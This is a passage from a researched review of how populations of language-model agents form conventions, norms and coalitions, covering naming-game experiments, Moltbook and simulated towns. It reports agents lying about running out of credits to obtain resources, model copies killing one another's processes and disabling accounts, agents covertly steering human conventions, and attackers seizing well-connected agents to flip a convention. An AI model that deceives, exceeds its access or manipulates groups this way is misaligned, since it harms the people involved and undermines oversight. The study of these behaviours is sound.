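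new belief = (1 − α) × old belief + α × word heard.

Even an undecided speaker has to say one word, and the listener treats that word as evidence. One chance choice therefore moves the average belief by an amount proportional to α/N. A few such accidents can decide which word a small group adopts, but in a large group they mostly cancel out, so a slight preference decides the outcome. Similarly, in population genetics, chance can overwhelm weak selection in a small population but not in a large one.

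In a population above the threshold size, every run ends with the same word, so agreement is no longer arbitrary by Anagnou and Salge's second test. Testing one agent or a small group does not show developers what a large deployment will settle on.

### How many agents it takes to overturn a convention

Flint Ashery and colleagues also started populations in full agreement on one letter and added committed agents, which always used the other. The critical mass is the smallest share of the population that must be committed agents for the rest to switch.

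| | Critical mass |
|---|---|
| Experiments with people | 25% |
| Theoretical models | 10% to 40% |
| Language-model agents, all free to meet | 2% to 67% |

The letter that tended to win from a fresh start was also harder to overturn. Populations of Llama 3.1 agents drifted from the weaker letter to the stronger one even without committed agents.

The range for language models is so wide partly because the experiments differed. The 2% figure comes from 48 Llama 3 70B agents that remembered three interactions each, and amounts to one committed agent. The 67% figure comes from 24 Llama 2 70B agents that remembered five each, and means that a majority, 16 of the 24, were committed.

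In practice, agents rarely meet at random. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) placed 10,000 simulated agents on networks, using the same measured probabilities. On the most unequal network, the median critical mass was 16% when the committed agents were placed at random, 3% when they were in the best-connected positions, and 35% when they were in the worst-connected ones. The best-connected agents averaged about 55 neighbours and the worst-connected about four, so a well-connected committed agent took part in more than 12 times as many interactions as a poorly connected one. An attacker who could take over the agents that exchange messages with everyone else might therefore need very few of them.

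Networks can also change which convention a population settles on. GPT-4o populations in which everyone could meet nearly always chose "she" over "he", but populations of 100,000 in which each agent had only four neighbours always chose "he". For most models, conventions were easier to overturn on networks than in populations where everyone could meet.

These populations can also include people. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) reports experimental evidence that language-model agents influence which conventions people settle on, through many small adjustments that each make sense locally. Someone looking at the resulting convention might not be able to tell that AI agents had influenced it.

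### Whether the agents only recall what they have read

Language models are trained on a great deal of writing about coordination games, and Barrie and Törnberg (2025) argue in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* that the agents may simply be reproducing it. They gave 14 models the rules from the experiment and asked each one ten times what the setup resembled, what to do after a success and how the game would end. Most models recognised a coordination game and advised repeating a successful choice. Fewer models, though still many, predicted that everyone would converge.

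Barrie and Törnberg also object that the experiment's code cuts an agent's options to the last name it matched on, which makes repeating that name trivial. Flint Ashery and colleagues reply that this rule is a standard part of the naming game. They add that it could explain why a pair keeps a name, but not how pairs that matched on different names all end up with the same one. They also argue that it could not explain why some names become the convention more often than others, since it treats all names alike.

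On recall, the reply points out that every model, when asked about the game, answered as if it were playing against a single partner. In a two-player game, the best plan after a success is to keep using the successful name, but if every pair in a population did that, different pairs would be stuck with different names. The reply also cites the results with committed minorities, where agents gave up the established name when enough partners used another, whereas agents following a remembered script would have kept it.

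These arguments are good evidence that the agents were not reproducing a remembered outcome, but the agents could still have been using a remembered strategy. An agent that had learned from books to copy its partner after a failure would also give way to a committed minority. Flint Ashery and colleagues accept that agents may draw on such prior knowledge, but say it would not matter, because the letter a population of Llama agents will choose is not written in any book.

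The later simulations support this part of their case. Simulated agents that chose only from tables of probabilities, with no ability to recognise the game or predict how it would end, behaved much like the real ones. Repeated meetings between agents with fixed reactions are therefore enough to produce both agreement and group bias. Large simulated Llama populations choosing between "less" and "more" never agreed, although the literature says that coordination games converge. But the tables came from trained models, so they cannot show how the reactions originated.

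One way to separate the two explanations is to train two models that differ only in whether their data includes writing about coordination games and conventions. If populations running on both models reached agreement in the same way, recall of that literature could not be the cause. Barrie and Törnberg think the problem is intractable without this kind of control over the training data. They also suggest inventing a game that no model has seen, or looking inside the model for signs of recognition. Rewording a known game is not enough, because a model can still recognise its structure. Neither side has run the two-model experiment, which would be expensive with a large model.

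Barrie and Törnberg note that people have a version of this problem too, since economics students are more likely than others to reach the textbook outcome in coordination games.

### Agreement without memory or reward

De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024; a version appeared in *Science Advances* in 2026), removed most of the features that could make their experiment resemble a game. Half the agents in a group began with one meaningless option, such as "k", and half with another, such as "z". The program picked one agent at a time, showed it a list of all the others and their current options, and asked which option it supported. There was no reward, no right answer, no memory of earlier rounds and no instruction to agree. The program also kept swapping the two labels at random so that a preference for one letter could not decide the result.

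Let m be the balance of opinion, which is 1 if everyone supports the first option, 0 if the group is evenly split and −1 if everyone supports the second. De Marzo and colleagues found that the probability that an agent picks the first option is roughly

P(m) = ½ [tanh(βm) + 1],

where tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1. They call β the majority force. If β is 0, the agent picks at random, and the larger β is, the more reliably it follows the majority. This curve fitted nine of the ten models they tested. The exception was GPT-3.5 Turbo, which sometimes went against a small majority.

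The same formula describes a simple magnet, the Curie-Weiss model, in which each atom tends to point the way most others do. The balance of opinion stops changing, apart from random fluctuations, when

m = tanh(βm).

Suppose 60% of agents support the first option, so m is 0.2. If β is 0.8, an agent picks that option with probability 58%, less than its current share, so the lead shrinks. The equation's only solution is then m = 0, an even split. If β is 1.5, the probability is 65%, so the lead grows. The equation now has a solution at m ≈ 0.86, since tanh(1.5 × 0.86) ≈ 0.86, and 93% of agents end up choosing the first option. By symmetry, there is another solution where 93% choose the second. A stable majority is possible only when β is greater than 1.

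A stable majority can still fall short of full agreement. Even when everyone else agrees, an agent dissents with a probability of about e^(−2β), which is roughly 5% if β is 1.5. A group of 50 would then have two or three dissenters at a time. The expected number falls below one when β is greater than ½ ln N, which is about 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. Below that threshold, full agreement occurs only when all the agents happen to conform at once, which is rare, and the expected wait for it grows exponentially with group size.

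For most models, the majority force also weakens as groups grow, which limits how many agents can reliably agree. De Marzo and colleagues estimated this limit at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's majority force was still well above the level needed for agreement at 1,000 agents, the largest group they tested. In one demonstration, 150 Llama 3 agents split into smaller groups whenever they failed to agree, until each group was small enough to agree.

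Models that scored higher on a general knowledge test could usually agree in larger groups. De Marzo and colleagues compare these group-size limits with Dunbar's number, an estimate that people can maintain around 200 relationships. The comparison is loose, because maintaining a relationship is much harder than reading a list of letters. All ten models date from 2024 or earlier.

Larger groups agree less easily in this experiment, while in the naming game they agree just as reliably as smaller ones and on a more predictable word. One explanation, from Flint and colleagues, is that an agent in the naming game meets one partner at a time, however large the population is, while De Marzo's agents have to respond to a list that grows with the group. The label-swapping also matters, because it removes the slight preferences that decide the outcome in large naming-game populations.

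De Marzo told ScienceAlert that conformity alone can leave a population of individually aligned agents in a stable but misaligned state (Öz, 2026, *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*). The experiment showed that agents conform, but it did not show that conformity causes harm, because neither option was wrong. A version with a correct answer would be needed to show whether agents abandon that answer when the majority is against it.

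### What could change if the agents also learned

None of these experiments replaced agents with copies of successful ones or gave agents a shared memory, so we can only infer how conventions would behave in an evolving population.

A convention could probably outlast the agents that created it if they were replaced gradually. A newcomer with an empty memory might start with the wrong letter, but Llama 3.1 tends to switch after one failure, so the newcomer would usually follow the convention by its second interaction. If a developer replaced every agent at once, the convention would disappear with their memories, unless the agents had recorded it in a shared folder or skill library like those in CORAL and SkillClaw. New agents could then follow it from their first interaction. Shared memory could also make a convention easier to overturn, because changing one note might have the same effect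 as a committed minority.

Copying agents according to their scores would tend to protect an existing convention, even a poor one. Suppose the naming game gave 150 points for matching on a new name and still gave 100 for matching on the old one. A lone agent using the new name would lose 50 points in every interaction. If a share p of the population used the new name, its users would expect 200p − 50 points and users of the old name 100 − 150p, so the new name would score higher only once p passed 43%. Below that share, selection would remove agents using the better name.

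Training could make a convention even more durable. If developers trained new models on records of the agents' work, the convention could become part of the weights, and deleting the shared notes would no longer remove it.

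## When a shared habit becomes an enforced norm

Once two coding agents have settled on a folder for their notes, neither gains by using a different one. Getting them to write the notes at all is harder, because each would complete more tasks by reading the other's notes and writing none of its own. Human groups often handle this kind of problem with norms, which are shared rules that members expect one another to follow. Members who break them face disapproval or punishment.

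A norm therefore has three features: a common rule, expectations about what others will do and what they think one ought to do, and a sanction for breaking the rule. *Norms*, an entry on Encyclopedia.com, describes sanctions as either material, such as a fine, or symbolic, such as an expression of disapproval. *The Evolution of Norms* adds that third parties who were not harmed can also have a duty to punish.

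Sanctions can make it worthwhile to follow a rule that agents would otherwise do better to break. Suppose coders that write up their repairs also impose a fine worth three tasks on any partner that doesn't. Against a partner that writes and fines, writing still earns six tasks, but keeping quiet now earns five instead of eight. Against a partner that does neither, writing earns three and keeping quiet earns five, as before. There are now two equilibria, one in which both coders write up their repairs and one in which neither does. Anagnou and Salge credit the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri with the point that norms can turn a social dilemma into a coordination game. They also cite earlier theoretical work in which punishment could stabilise almost any behaviour, useful or not.

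### A shared word, a scolding and a fine

Agents that all use the same word for an object share a rule, and each may expect the others to follow it, but nobody penalises a breach. By the three marks, the shared names in Flint Ashery and colleagues' naming game are therefore only conventions. Two agents lost 50 points when their names didn't match, but the program deducted the points automatically from both, including the one that had followed the rule. Anagnou and Salge count these conventions as norms because of that loss, provided that different runs can settle on different names.

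Agents that scold a rule-breaker come closer to enforcing a norm. The scolding suggests that they have a rule and expect others to keep it, and disapproval is a symbolic sanction. Its effect depends on the target. A person may lose friends or feel ashamed after a public telling-off, but the same reply doesn't penalize an agent that never reads it.

All three marks are clearly present when scolding makes an agent lose something, such as points or future partners, and the agent follows the rule to avoid that loss. If the other agents could no longer impose that loss, the behaviour should fade, unless the agents had internalised the rule, as people often do.

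### Punishing those who fail to punish

Enforcement creates its own dilemma. Punishing lowers an agent's own payoff, while everyone benefits from the order it produces, so each agent would rather leave it to others. In 1986 the political scientist Robert Axelrod studied metanorms, which are norms about enforcing other norms, as a solution. In his version, agents punish anyone who sees cheating and lets it pass.

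Axelrod simulated 20 simple agents. Each agent's boldness set how readily it cheated, and its vengefulness set how readily it punished cheats. Successful agents left more copies. *Analysis of Norms Game in networked societies* reports that, without a metanorm, vengeful agents at first drove boldness down, but then vengefulness became rare, boldness rose again and the norm collapsed. Two of the five runs ended with boldness near its maximum and almost no vengefulness.

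Suppose an agent gains 30 points by cheating, and each punishment takes 90 points from the cheater and 20 from the punisher, the same proportions as in Axelrod's game. Cheating raises an agent's expected score only if the chance of punishment is below one third, because 90 × ⅓ = 30. An agent that sees another agent cheat saves 20 points by not punishing it. If a metanorm, which punishes agents for letting cheaters go unpunished, carries the same 90-point penalty, not punishing becomes the worse choice once the chance of being punished for it exceeds about 22%, because 90 × 0.22 ≈ 20.

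The metanorm has the same weakness, since an agent that punishes a bystander also loses 20 points. Axelrod got around this by using one number, vengefulness, to set how readily an agent punishes both cheats and bystanders. *Analysis of Norms Game in networked societies* reports that when the two are set separately, evolution drives the willingness to punish bystanders towards its minimum. A developer who chose which AI agents to copy by their individual scores could expect the same result, unless a model's readiness to punish cheats also made it ready to punish bystanders.

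### Agents that argue about cheating

Horiguchi, Yoshida and Ikegami (2024), in *Evolution of Social Norms in LLM Agents using Natural Language*, had seven GPT-4 agents play a version of this game. Each agent either took a test worth about 50 points or cheated for about 30 more. The program announced the scores and which agents had cheated. The agents then took turns to speak, and a speaker could punish any other agent by name. Each agent's prompt gave it ratings out of seven for boldness and vengefulness.

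Agents punished most when both ratings were high. In two of the ten runs with high ratings, nearly everyone cheated, and the agents punished those who had punished cheating for disrupting order. In two other runs, a cheat retaliated when an honest agent punished a fellow cheat. Horiguchi and colleagues call this a type of metanorm, which their abstract defines as punishing those who do not punish cheating. Their agents did almost the opposite, because punishing the punishers protects cheating. The agents still seem to be enforcing a common rule, though a harmful one.

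Horiguchi and colleagues then let the ratings evolve for 40 generations. The two highest scorers left two copies each, the middle three left one each, and the bottom two left none. The program also changed one rating at random. Average boldness and vengefulness circled around middling values, while punishment rose and then settled.

Another version replaced the ratings with a personality description of about ten words, which the model rephrased each generation. Many agents were cheating in one of the five populations, while cheats soon disappeared from two others. Populations can therefore end up with different rules, as one would expect of norms, but the outcome also depended on the random personalities each population started with. The experiment didn't include a comparison with random copying, so some of the change may have come from mutation bias in the rephrasing.

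### Paying to punish and paying to reward

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Piedrahita and colleagues let agents avoid enforcement. Seven agents running on the same fixed model played 15 rounds. In each round, every agent joined either a group with sanctions or a group without them, received 20 tokens, and chose how many to contribute to its group's fund. The program multiplied each fund by 1.6 and divided it equally among the group's members.

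Members of the group with sanctions received 20 more tokens, which they could keep or spend on one another. Each token spent either raised another member's payoff by one or lowered it by three. If nobody used sanctions, each member earned 20 × 1.6 + 20 = 52 tokens when everyone contributed everything and 40 when nobody contributed. Agents could see the previous five rounds, but the program changed their labels every round, so they could not build reputations or retaliate against a particular member for earlier rounds. No agent was copied or replaced, and only the history they saw changed between rounds.

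| | Average contribution | Chose the group with sanctions | Punishments per reward | Average payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, in a 2006 experiment | 18.3 | 93% by the end | 1.66 | – |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0.00 | 48.1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.9 | 58.9% | 0.50 | 41.4 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, high effort (one run) | 12.6 | 70.5% | 0.88 | 37.0 |
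| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% | 0.60 | 39.8 |

All the models rewarded more often than they punished, whereas people did the reverse. This may be partly because a reward only moves a token from one agent to another, while a punishment destroys four tokens, one from the punisher and three from the target. The high-effort o3-mini agents had the highest ratio of punishments to rewards, and they earned less than the 40 tokens they would have had if nobody had contributed or punished.

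GPT-4o agents contributed about two thirds of their tokens with almost no punishment. The threat of punishment may have been enough, or they may have contributed even if no one could punish them. Agents could choose between the two groups in every round, so comparing the groups' averages cannot separate the effect of sanctions from the kind of agent that chose them. Randomly assigning agents to groups would separate the two.

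### Who supplies the stakes

Anagnou and Salge object that in experiments like these, the researchers decide what is at stake for the agents. They define a stake as something that, when threatened by others, changes an agent's behaviour. Vallinder and Hughes told agents in the donor game to maximise their final resources. Horiguchi and colleagues copied the highest-scoring agents. *Corrupted by Reasoning* set no explicit goal, but its prompts described the payoffs of a "public goods game", which a model would probably recognise from its training data.

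Formal models already predict that payoffs of this kind produce norms. The experiments therefore show that language models can sustain a norm when given a reason to, but not which norms they would form without one. Experiments with people also specify payoffs, but researchers know far more about what people care about outside the laboratory.

Agents doing real work often have no score. Anagnou and Salge give the example of a purchasing agent that is told to "get a good deal" but also tries to be helpful to the supplier's agent. Its training and the wording of its instructions determine which aim affects its behaviour more.

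Some evidence suggests that models respond to social stakes even when no experimenter has attached a payoff to them. Anagnou and Salge describe a study in which models voted in a simulated meeting on questions with no correct answer. Five of the six models conformed more when given a social reason to, such as a named ballot or a vote that would count in a performance review. They call this an emulated stake, meaning that the model acts as if other people's opinions matter because it learned from text by people to whom such opinions did matter. To find norms that rest on these stakes, they propose giving groups of agents the same situation with and without explicit payoffs, and comparing models before and after fine-tuning.

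Sanctions can fail even when agents have something to lose. *Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) describes a simulated town of ten Grok agents in which crimes earned influence points and sanctions took them away. The median time from a sanction to the same agent's next crime was one hour of game time. One agent, Anchor, received 54 of the 57 sanctions. Its prompt asked it to "manufacture productive conflict", and in its reasoning it treated reports against it as more conflict, not as a loss.

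Another possible explanation is that some crimes gained agents more points than they lost, even with sanctions. Intimidation, one kind of crime, earned 80 points, and a proven report took away 210, but agents reported only about a third of crimes. Even if every report had led to a sanction, the average penalty would have been about 69 points per crime, less than intimidation earned. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that agents ignore sanctions in general.

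### Moltbook

Moltbook, which opened in late January 2026, let AI agents interact without an experimenter setting payoffs. It worked like Reddit, except that only agents were supposed to post, comment and vote, while their human creators watched. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) reports that by early March Moltbook had 5,400 communities and 1.3 million posts from more than 120,000 agents.

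People still steered the agents. Moltbook was available as an add-on for OpenClaw, an open-source program that runs an AI agent on its owner's computer. A person had to verify each agent by email and with a post on X. Every 30 minutes, the agent downloaded a checklist from Moltbook's server and followed it, reading the feed and perhaps commenting or posting. Moltbook's instructions to agents included "be the friend who shows up". Owners could presumably also ask their agents for particular posts, and readers can't tell from a post whose idea it was.

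Zerhoudi and colleagues used archived copies of Moltbook's instruction files to show that the files changed six times in 40 days. Hard limits, such as a cap on how often agents could post, changed behaviour at once. Advice to upvote good posts or stay on topic had little effect until it became a step in the checklist. A redesign of the checklist at the start of March halved the number of posts per day. So when many Moltbook agents did the same thing, they may have been following a shared instruction rather than responding to pressure from other agents. Anagnou and Salge call this kind of cause environmental scaffolding, and they do not count the shared behaviour it produces as a norm.

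*Meta to Acquire Moltbook, Viral Social Network for AI Agents* (Bloomberg, 2026) reported that Meta said on 10 March it had agreed to buy Moltbook. The companies did not disclose the terms. According to *Meta acquires Moltbook, the AI agent social network* (Ars Technica, 2026), Moltbook's creator, Matt Schlicht, and his business partner, Ben Parr, were to join Meta Superintelligence Labs. A Meta spokesperson singled out the "always-on directory" through which Moltbook connected agents.

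De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, analysed over 4 million posts and 19 million comments from about 185,000 active agents on Moltbook. They found many of the statistical patterns seen in human online communities, including very unequal levels of activity and attention that fades as a post ages. These aggregate patterns do not show whether the agents enforced any rules.

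### Whether a critical reply enforces anything

In *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, Manik and Wang (2026) looked for enforcement in 39,026 posts and 5,712 comments. They counted a post as an instruction if it contained any term from a list that included "run", "should" and "how to", and 18.4% of posts did. They also sorted replies by keyword, counting words such as "unsafe" and "risky" as signs of norm enforcement. These warnings made up a larger share of the replies to instructions than of the replies to other posts, and hostile replies were rare in both groups. Manik and Wang conclude that the agents selectively regulated risky instructions.

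Keywords do not reliably identify risk or enforcement. Keyword matching would count a post that says "you should change your password" as an instruction, and a reply agreeing that old passwords are unsafe as enforcement. Most replies fell into neither the approval nor the warning category, and approvals outnumbered warnings.

*MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examined a clearer provocation. Agents could trade in a Moltbook token by posting short blocks of code, and on 9 February these made up 96% of all posts. Feng and colleagues found 886 posts discussing the tokens in communities unrelated to cryptocurrency, and 305 of them were complaints. Some complaints came from communities that had received no token posts, which resembles enforcement by third parties. But agents made about 600,000 token posts in the first month, nearly 2,000 for every complaint, and the complaints don't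 show that any agent stopped making them.

Feng and colleagues also report that 130 of the 189 communities they analysed had at least one recurring type of post clear enough to count as a norm. The token posts counted because they all used the same code format. A recurring format is a shared habit, but it need not be enforced by sanctions.

Scolding an agent on Moltbook was unlikely to change its behavior. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 91.4% of authors never returned to their own threads, and describe the agents as having no persistent memory between sessions. Only 3.3% of interactions were reciprocal, compared with 22% to 60% on human platforms. Agents could also downvote, but only 1,084 of 6.7 million comments received a downvote.

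Feng and colleagues found that agents posted more after their most upvoted post than before it, which suggests that they responded to approval. However, an agent whose most upvoted post happened to come early would have made most of its posts afterwards even if votes had no effect on it.

If disapproval counts as a sanction whatever its effect, Moltbook's agents tried to enforce rules. To show that they succeeded, researchers would need evidence that scolded agents broke the rule less often afterwards than similar unscolded agents, or that onlookers learned from the scolding. Manik and Wang had no data on what agents did after reading a post or a reply. A platform could test this by hiding critical replies from a random half of authors. The test would have to measure what agents do because, as Anagnou and Salge warn, an agent may apologise and promise to change without changing.

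### Fifteen days in a simulated town

In November 2026, news stories such as Yetman's *Researchers Left AI Agents In A Simulation Without Supervision* (2026) described simulated societies of AI agents, some of which ended in violence and death. The original report, *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026), from the company Emergence AI, describes five simulated towns of ten agents each, run for 15 days. Four of the towns each used a different model for all ten agents, and the fifth mixed the four models.

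The agents could pass laws with 70% of the vote. The rules prohibited theft, violence, arson, deception and hoarding. Agents died if they ran out of energy or if the others voted to remove them. The models stayed fixed, but the agents built up memories and relationships. No agent left copies of itself, so these were not evolving populations.

Akkil and colleagues used 11 indicators to describe how well each society functioned, including the four below. Crimes are successful punches, thefts and acts of arson.

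| | Agents alive at the end | Crimes | Articles added to the constitution | Confirmed deceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 32 | 18 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | 12 | 5 |
| Mixed | 3 | 237 | 15 | 12 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 183 | 0 | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The crime totals for Gemini, Grok and GPT-5-mini come from Yetman, and the other figures come from Akkil and colleagues, who ran each town several times and say the broad outcomes were consistent. However, the figures describe one run of each town. Most of the models were cheaper versions rather than their makers' best.

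The Claude town was the only one where every agent survived and none committed a crime. Its agents cast 332 votes on 58 proposals, and 98% of the votes were in favour. Akkil and colleagues regard anything above 85% as rubber-stamping. The town also had the most confirmed deceptions, even though the rules forbade deception. Typically, an agent told others it had run out of credits and would shut down unless someone sent it one, when the ledger showed it still had some.

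Survival was a poor measure of order. All ten Gemini agents survived despite 683 crimes. The GPT-5-mini agents committed only two crimes but died within a week because they did not maintain their energy supply. Hyland-Wood and colleagues infer from the town's logs that lack of energy probably caused the other deaths too.

Every town began with written rules, but Hyland-Wood and colleagues point out that reporting a crime at the police station had no effect. Agents could still vote to sanction an offender. The Claude agents committed no crimes for others to punish, so their restraint probably came more from the model's training than from enforcement by the other agents.

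The mixed town offers better evidence that agents influenced each other's behavior. Crimes made up 4.6% of Grok agents' actions in their own town, but only 0.4% in the mixed one. Akkil and colleagues attribute this drop to the example of a more law-abiding majority, and call such shifts normative drift. Agents could also drift toward more crime, since the two Claude agents committed three crimes in 8,168 actions.

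These numbers come from very few agents. The mixed town had three Grok agents and three Gemini agents. Two of the Gemini agents committed 216 of the 237 crimes and the third committed three, so agents running on the same model could behave very differently. The Grok agents may also have had fewer attacks to retaliate against than in their own town, which would have lowered their crime rate even without a shared rule.

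## How agents form coalitions

A coalition is a subset of agents that act together for their joint benefit and can exclude others. For example, a norm that requires coders to write up their repairs benefits everyone who can read the notes, but two coders might do even better by showing their notes only to each other and leaving a third to work alone.

An agent joins a coalition because it expects to gain, so not every group of cooperating agents is a coalition. MetaGPT, one of the systems covered in *Game-Theoretic Lens on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), gives its agents roles such as project manager, architect and developer. These agents form a team, but they did not choose one another and can't leave for better partners. *CoEvolve* (2026) mentions newer systems that reorganise a team based on its results, but they do this to improve the team's work, not because individual agents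 expect to gain.

Copies of one agent have similar habits, but they do not automatically form a coalition, because their instructions can set them against each other. In an experiment from Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), three copies of the same model had to rewrite one program, each in a different language. At first, none of them knew about the others. The copies soon assumed that someone was deliberately obstructing them, and began killing one another's processes and disabling one another's accounts. With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of the 120 runs ended in a truce, but most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled.

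### Why a better offer can break any alliance

Game theorists describe a coalition by its value, v(S), the most that a group S can secure without help from anyone else. Suppose agents A, B and C compete for a contract that pays 90, and the work takes at least two of them. A single agent then has a value of 0, and any pair, or all three together, has a value of 90.

The core is the set of divisions that no group can improve on by breaking away. If x is an agent's share, a division in the core must satisfy

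x_A + x_B ≥ 90, x_A + x_C ≥ 90 and x_B + x_C ≥ 90.

Adding the three conditions gives 2(x_A + x_B + x_C) ≥ 270, so the shares must total at least 135. Only 90 is available to divide, so the core is empty.

This means that the agent left out of any alliance can offer one of its members a better deal. If A and B agree to take 45 each, C can offer B 50 and keep 40. A, which now has nothing, can offer C 45 and keep 45. B can then offer A 50, which reunites A and B on different terms, and the bidding can start again. Alliances might still last if changing partners is slow, or if B foresees that C could desert it in turn.

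The core is no longer empty if one agent is indispensable. Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, in *The Core*, a set of course slides, show that in all-or-nothing games like this one, the core is empty exactly when no player has a veto. Suppose only A has a tool that the contract requires, so B and C can't win without it. The only division in the core then gives A all 90. If B had any share, A and C could win the contract without B and split that share between themselves.

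### Choosing a group instead of a share

Agents can't always bargain over shares. In a hedonic game, each agent ranks the groups it could belong to and cares only about who else is in its own group. *Hedonic games* (Aziz and Savani, 2016) describes the field as the study of which coalitions will form and which arrangements are better for society. An arrangement passes one common test, Nash stability, if no agent would rather switch groups by itself or work alone.

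Suppose the contract's rules require the members of a group to split the 90 equally. C can no longer tempt B away from A, because B would get 45 either way. But C would rather join them and get 30 than get nothing, and under Nash stability it can do so without their consent. The only Nash-stable arrangement is therefore all three together with 30 each, even though A and B would both gain by leaving as a pair.

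Nash stability thus doesn't account for members keeping others out or agents leaving together. A weaker test, individual stability, lets an agent join a group only if no existing member would be worse off. By that test, A and B can keep C out, so their alliance is stable.

### Six language models choose their partners

In *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) had six agents sort themselves into groups to answer questions. Two ran on GPT-4, two on Claude 3 Opus and two on Llama 3 70B, all models from 2024. Each agent had scores for mathematics, factual knowledge and logic. The models did not change and no agent was copied or replaced, so only group membership could change.

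The value of a group depends on the best score that any member has in each skill:

v(S) = average of the three best scores − 0.15 × |S|^1.3,

where |S| is the number of members. The subtraction stands for the cost of coordinating, which rises faster than the group grows. Members share the value equally.

In each round, the agents considered whether to stay or move, and at most one moved. A prompting method called Coalition-of-Thought took them through five steps: list the members' skills, look for gaps and overlaps, estimate how well each group would do, estimate the cost of coordination, and state a preference. An episode ended when no agent wanted to move or after 30 rounds. Guo and colleagues then asked every agent about each alternative three times, took the majority answer, and counted the arrangement as stable if no agent wanted to leave. They ran 400 episodes for each method.

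| | Episodes ending in a stable arrangement | Consistency of repeated answers | Accuracy on the questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 41.8% | 64% | 72% |
| Ordinary step-by-step reasoning | 58.4% | 74% | 75% |
| Majority of several lines of reasoning | 62.7% | 79% | 77% |
| Coalition-of-Thought | 73.2% | 86% | 81% |

Random groups were stable 28.3% of the time. Under Coalition-of-Thought, stability fell from 82.3% with four agents to 57.2% with ten. A population running entirely on Claude was stable 81.2% of the time, more than the mixed population, but answered only 74% of questions correctly.

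These percentages show whether agents said they wanted to stay, not whether staying was best for them, so an agent that always answered "stay" would have looked perfectly stable. According to the formula and the published skill scores, an agent working alone gets between 0.51 and 0.57, while no agent in a pair gets more than 0.19, and larger groups do worse still. Every agent should therefore work alone, and the only Nash-stable arrangement is six groups of one. Yet the average group had 2.1 members. The agents had to estimate the coordination penalty themselves, and they may have greatly underestimated it.

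### What the stability guarantee depends on

Guo and colleagues also prove that stable groups must form under certain conditions. The main condition is that whenever an agent moves to benefit itself, the total value of all the groups rises. The total can't rise forever, so agents must eventually stop moving, and they stop only when none of them wants to move. The proof also requires that replacing a member with a more capable one never lowers a group's value, and that agents judge values accurately enough to tell any two unequal options apart.

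The models did not meet the last condition. The smallest difference between two options was about 0.08, which allows an error of up to 0.04. The measured errors were 0.14 for Claude, 0.15 for GPT-4 and 0.22 for Llama.

A second theorem therefore gives only a minimum probability of stability. It multiplies the chance that agents answer consistently by the chance that consistent answers lead to a stable arrangement. With five close decisions and ten easy ones, this gives

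0.86⁵ × 0.98¹⁰ × 0.90 ≈ 0.35.

The observed 73.2% is well above this minimum, but the 0.90 used to calculate the minimum came from the experiment itself. The theorem's formula guarantees only 0.38 for that factor, which lowers the minimum to about 15%, less than random groups achieved. The calculation also assumes the agents decide independently, which Guo and colleagues acknowledge is a simplification.

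Most of the guarantee comes from the protocol. Its designers fixed the value of each group, required equal shares, let one agent move at a time and assumed truthful answers. The agents only need to be consistent. If they could bargain over shares, there might be no stable outcome, as the three-agent contract shows. They might also misreport their preferences to influence where others end up, a problem that Guo and colleagues leave to future work.

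The guarantee in *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) depends more explicitly on the protocol. It requires a mechanism with "verified best-response moves", so something has to check that each move is the agent's best option. The probability of stability is then at least 1 − nε − η, where n is the number of agents, ε is the chance that an agent reasons wrongly, and η is the chance that looking a few steps ahead isn't enough. With 16 agents, this lower bound falls to zero by the time ε reaches about 6%.

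### Favouring agents of the same kind

Agents might also group together because they prefer their own kind. The evidence for this differs depending on whether agents must recognise their own kind themselves or have labels that identify it.

Models tend to choose model-written text over human-written text, but there is little sign that they favour their own. In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, Żatuchin (2026) reanalysed an experiment by Laurito and colleagues in which five models chose between human and model-written descriptions of products, research papers and films. The models chose GPT-4's product descriptions 77% to 95% of the time, while human judges chose them 36% of the time. After adjusting for how appealing each writer's text was and how strongly each chooser favoured model-written text, models chose their own text only 1.9 percentage points more often than expected, which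 could be chance. The analysis would probably have detected a preference of 3.4 points or more, so any preference for their own text is much smaller than their shared preference for model-written text.

Group labels can change how easily peers sway an agent. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) tested 12 open models on questions after showing them seven peers who all gave the same wrong answer. The models adopted that answer 13.3% of the time when the peers had no label, 16.7% when the peers were labelled as members of the model's own group, and 7.6% when they were labelled as members of another group. Even an arbitrary division into blue and green had this effect, and a green majority persuaded a blue agent only 4.2% of the time. Most of the difference disappeared when the models reasoned step by step before answering.

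Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026), in *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, tested whether labels also divide agents that talk to one another. Groups of 9 to 25 agents, drawn from three to five model families, had to elect a leader or vote members out. Each agent sent its vote and a short message to two others of its choice. Del Giudice and colleagues then looked for clusters of agents whose votes followed one another's. When family labels were visible, the clusters matched the labels in all 24 experiments. Without labels, the clusters matched the agents' real families in none of 12 experiments.

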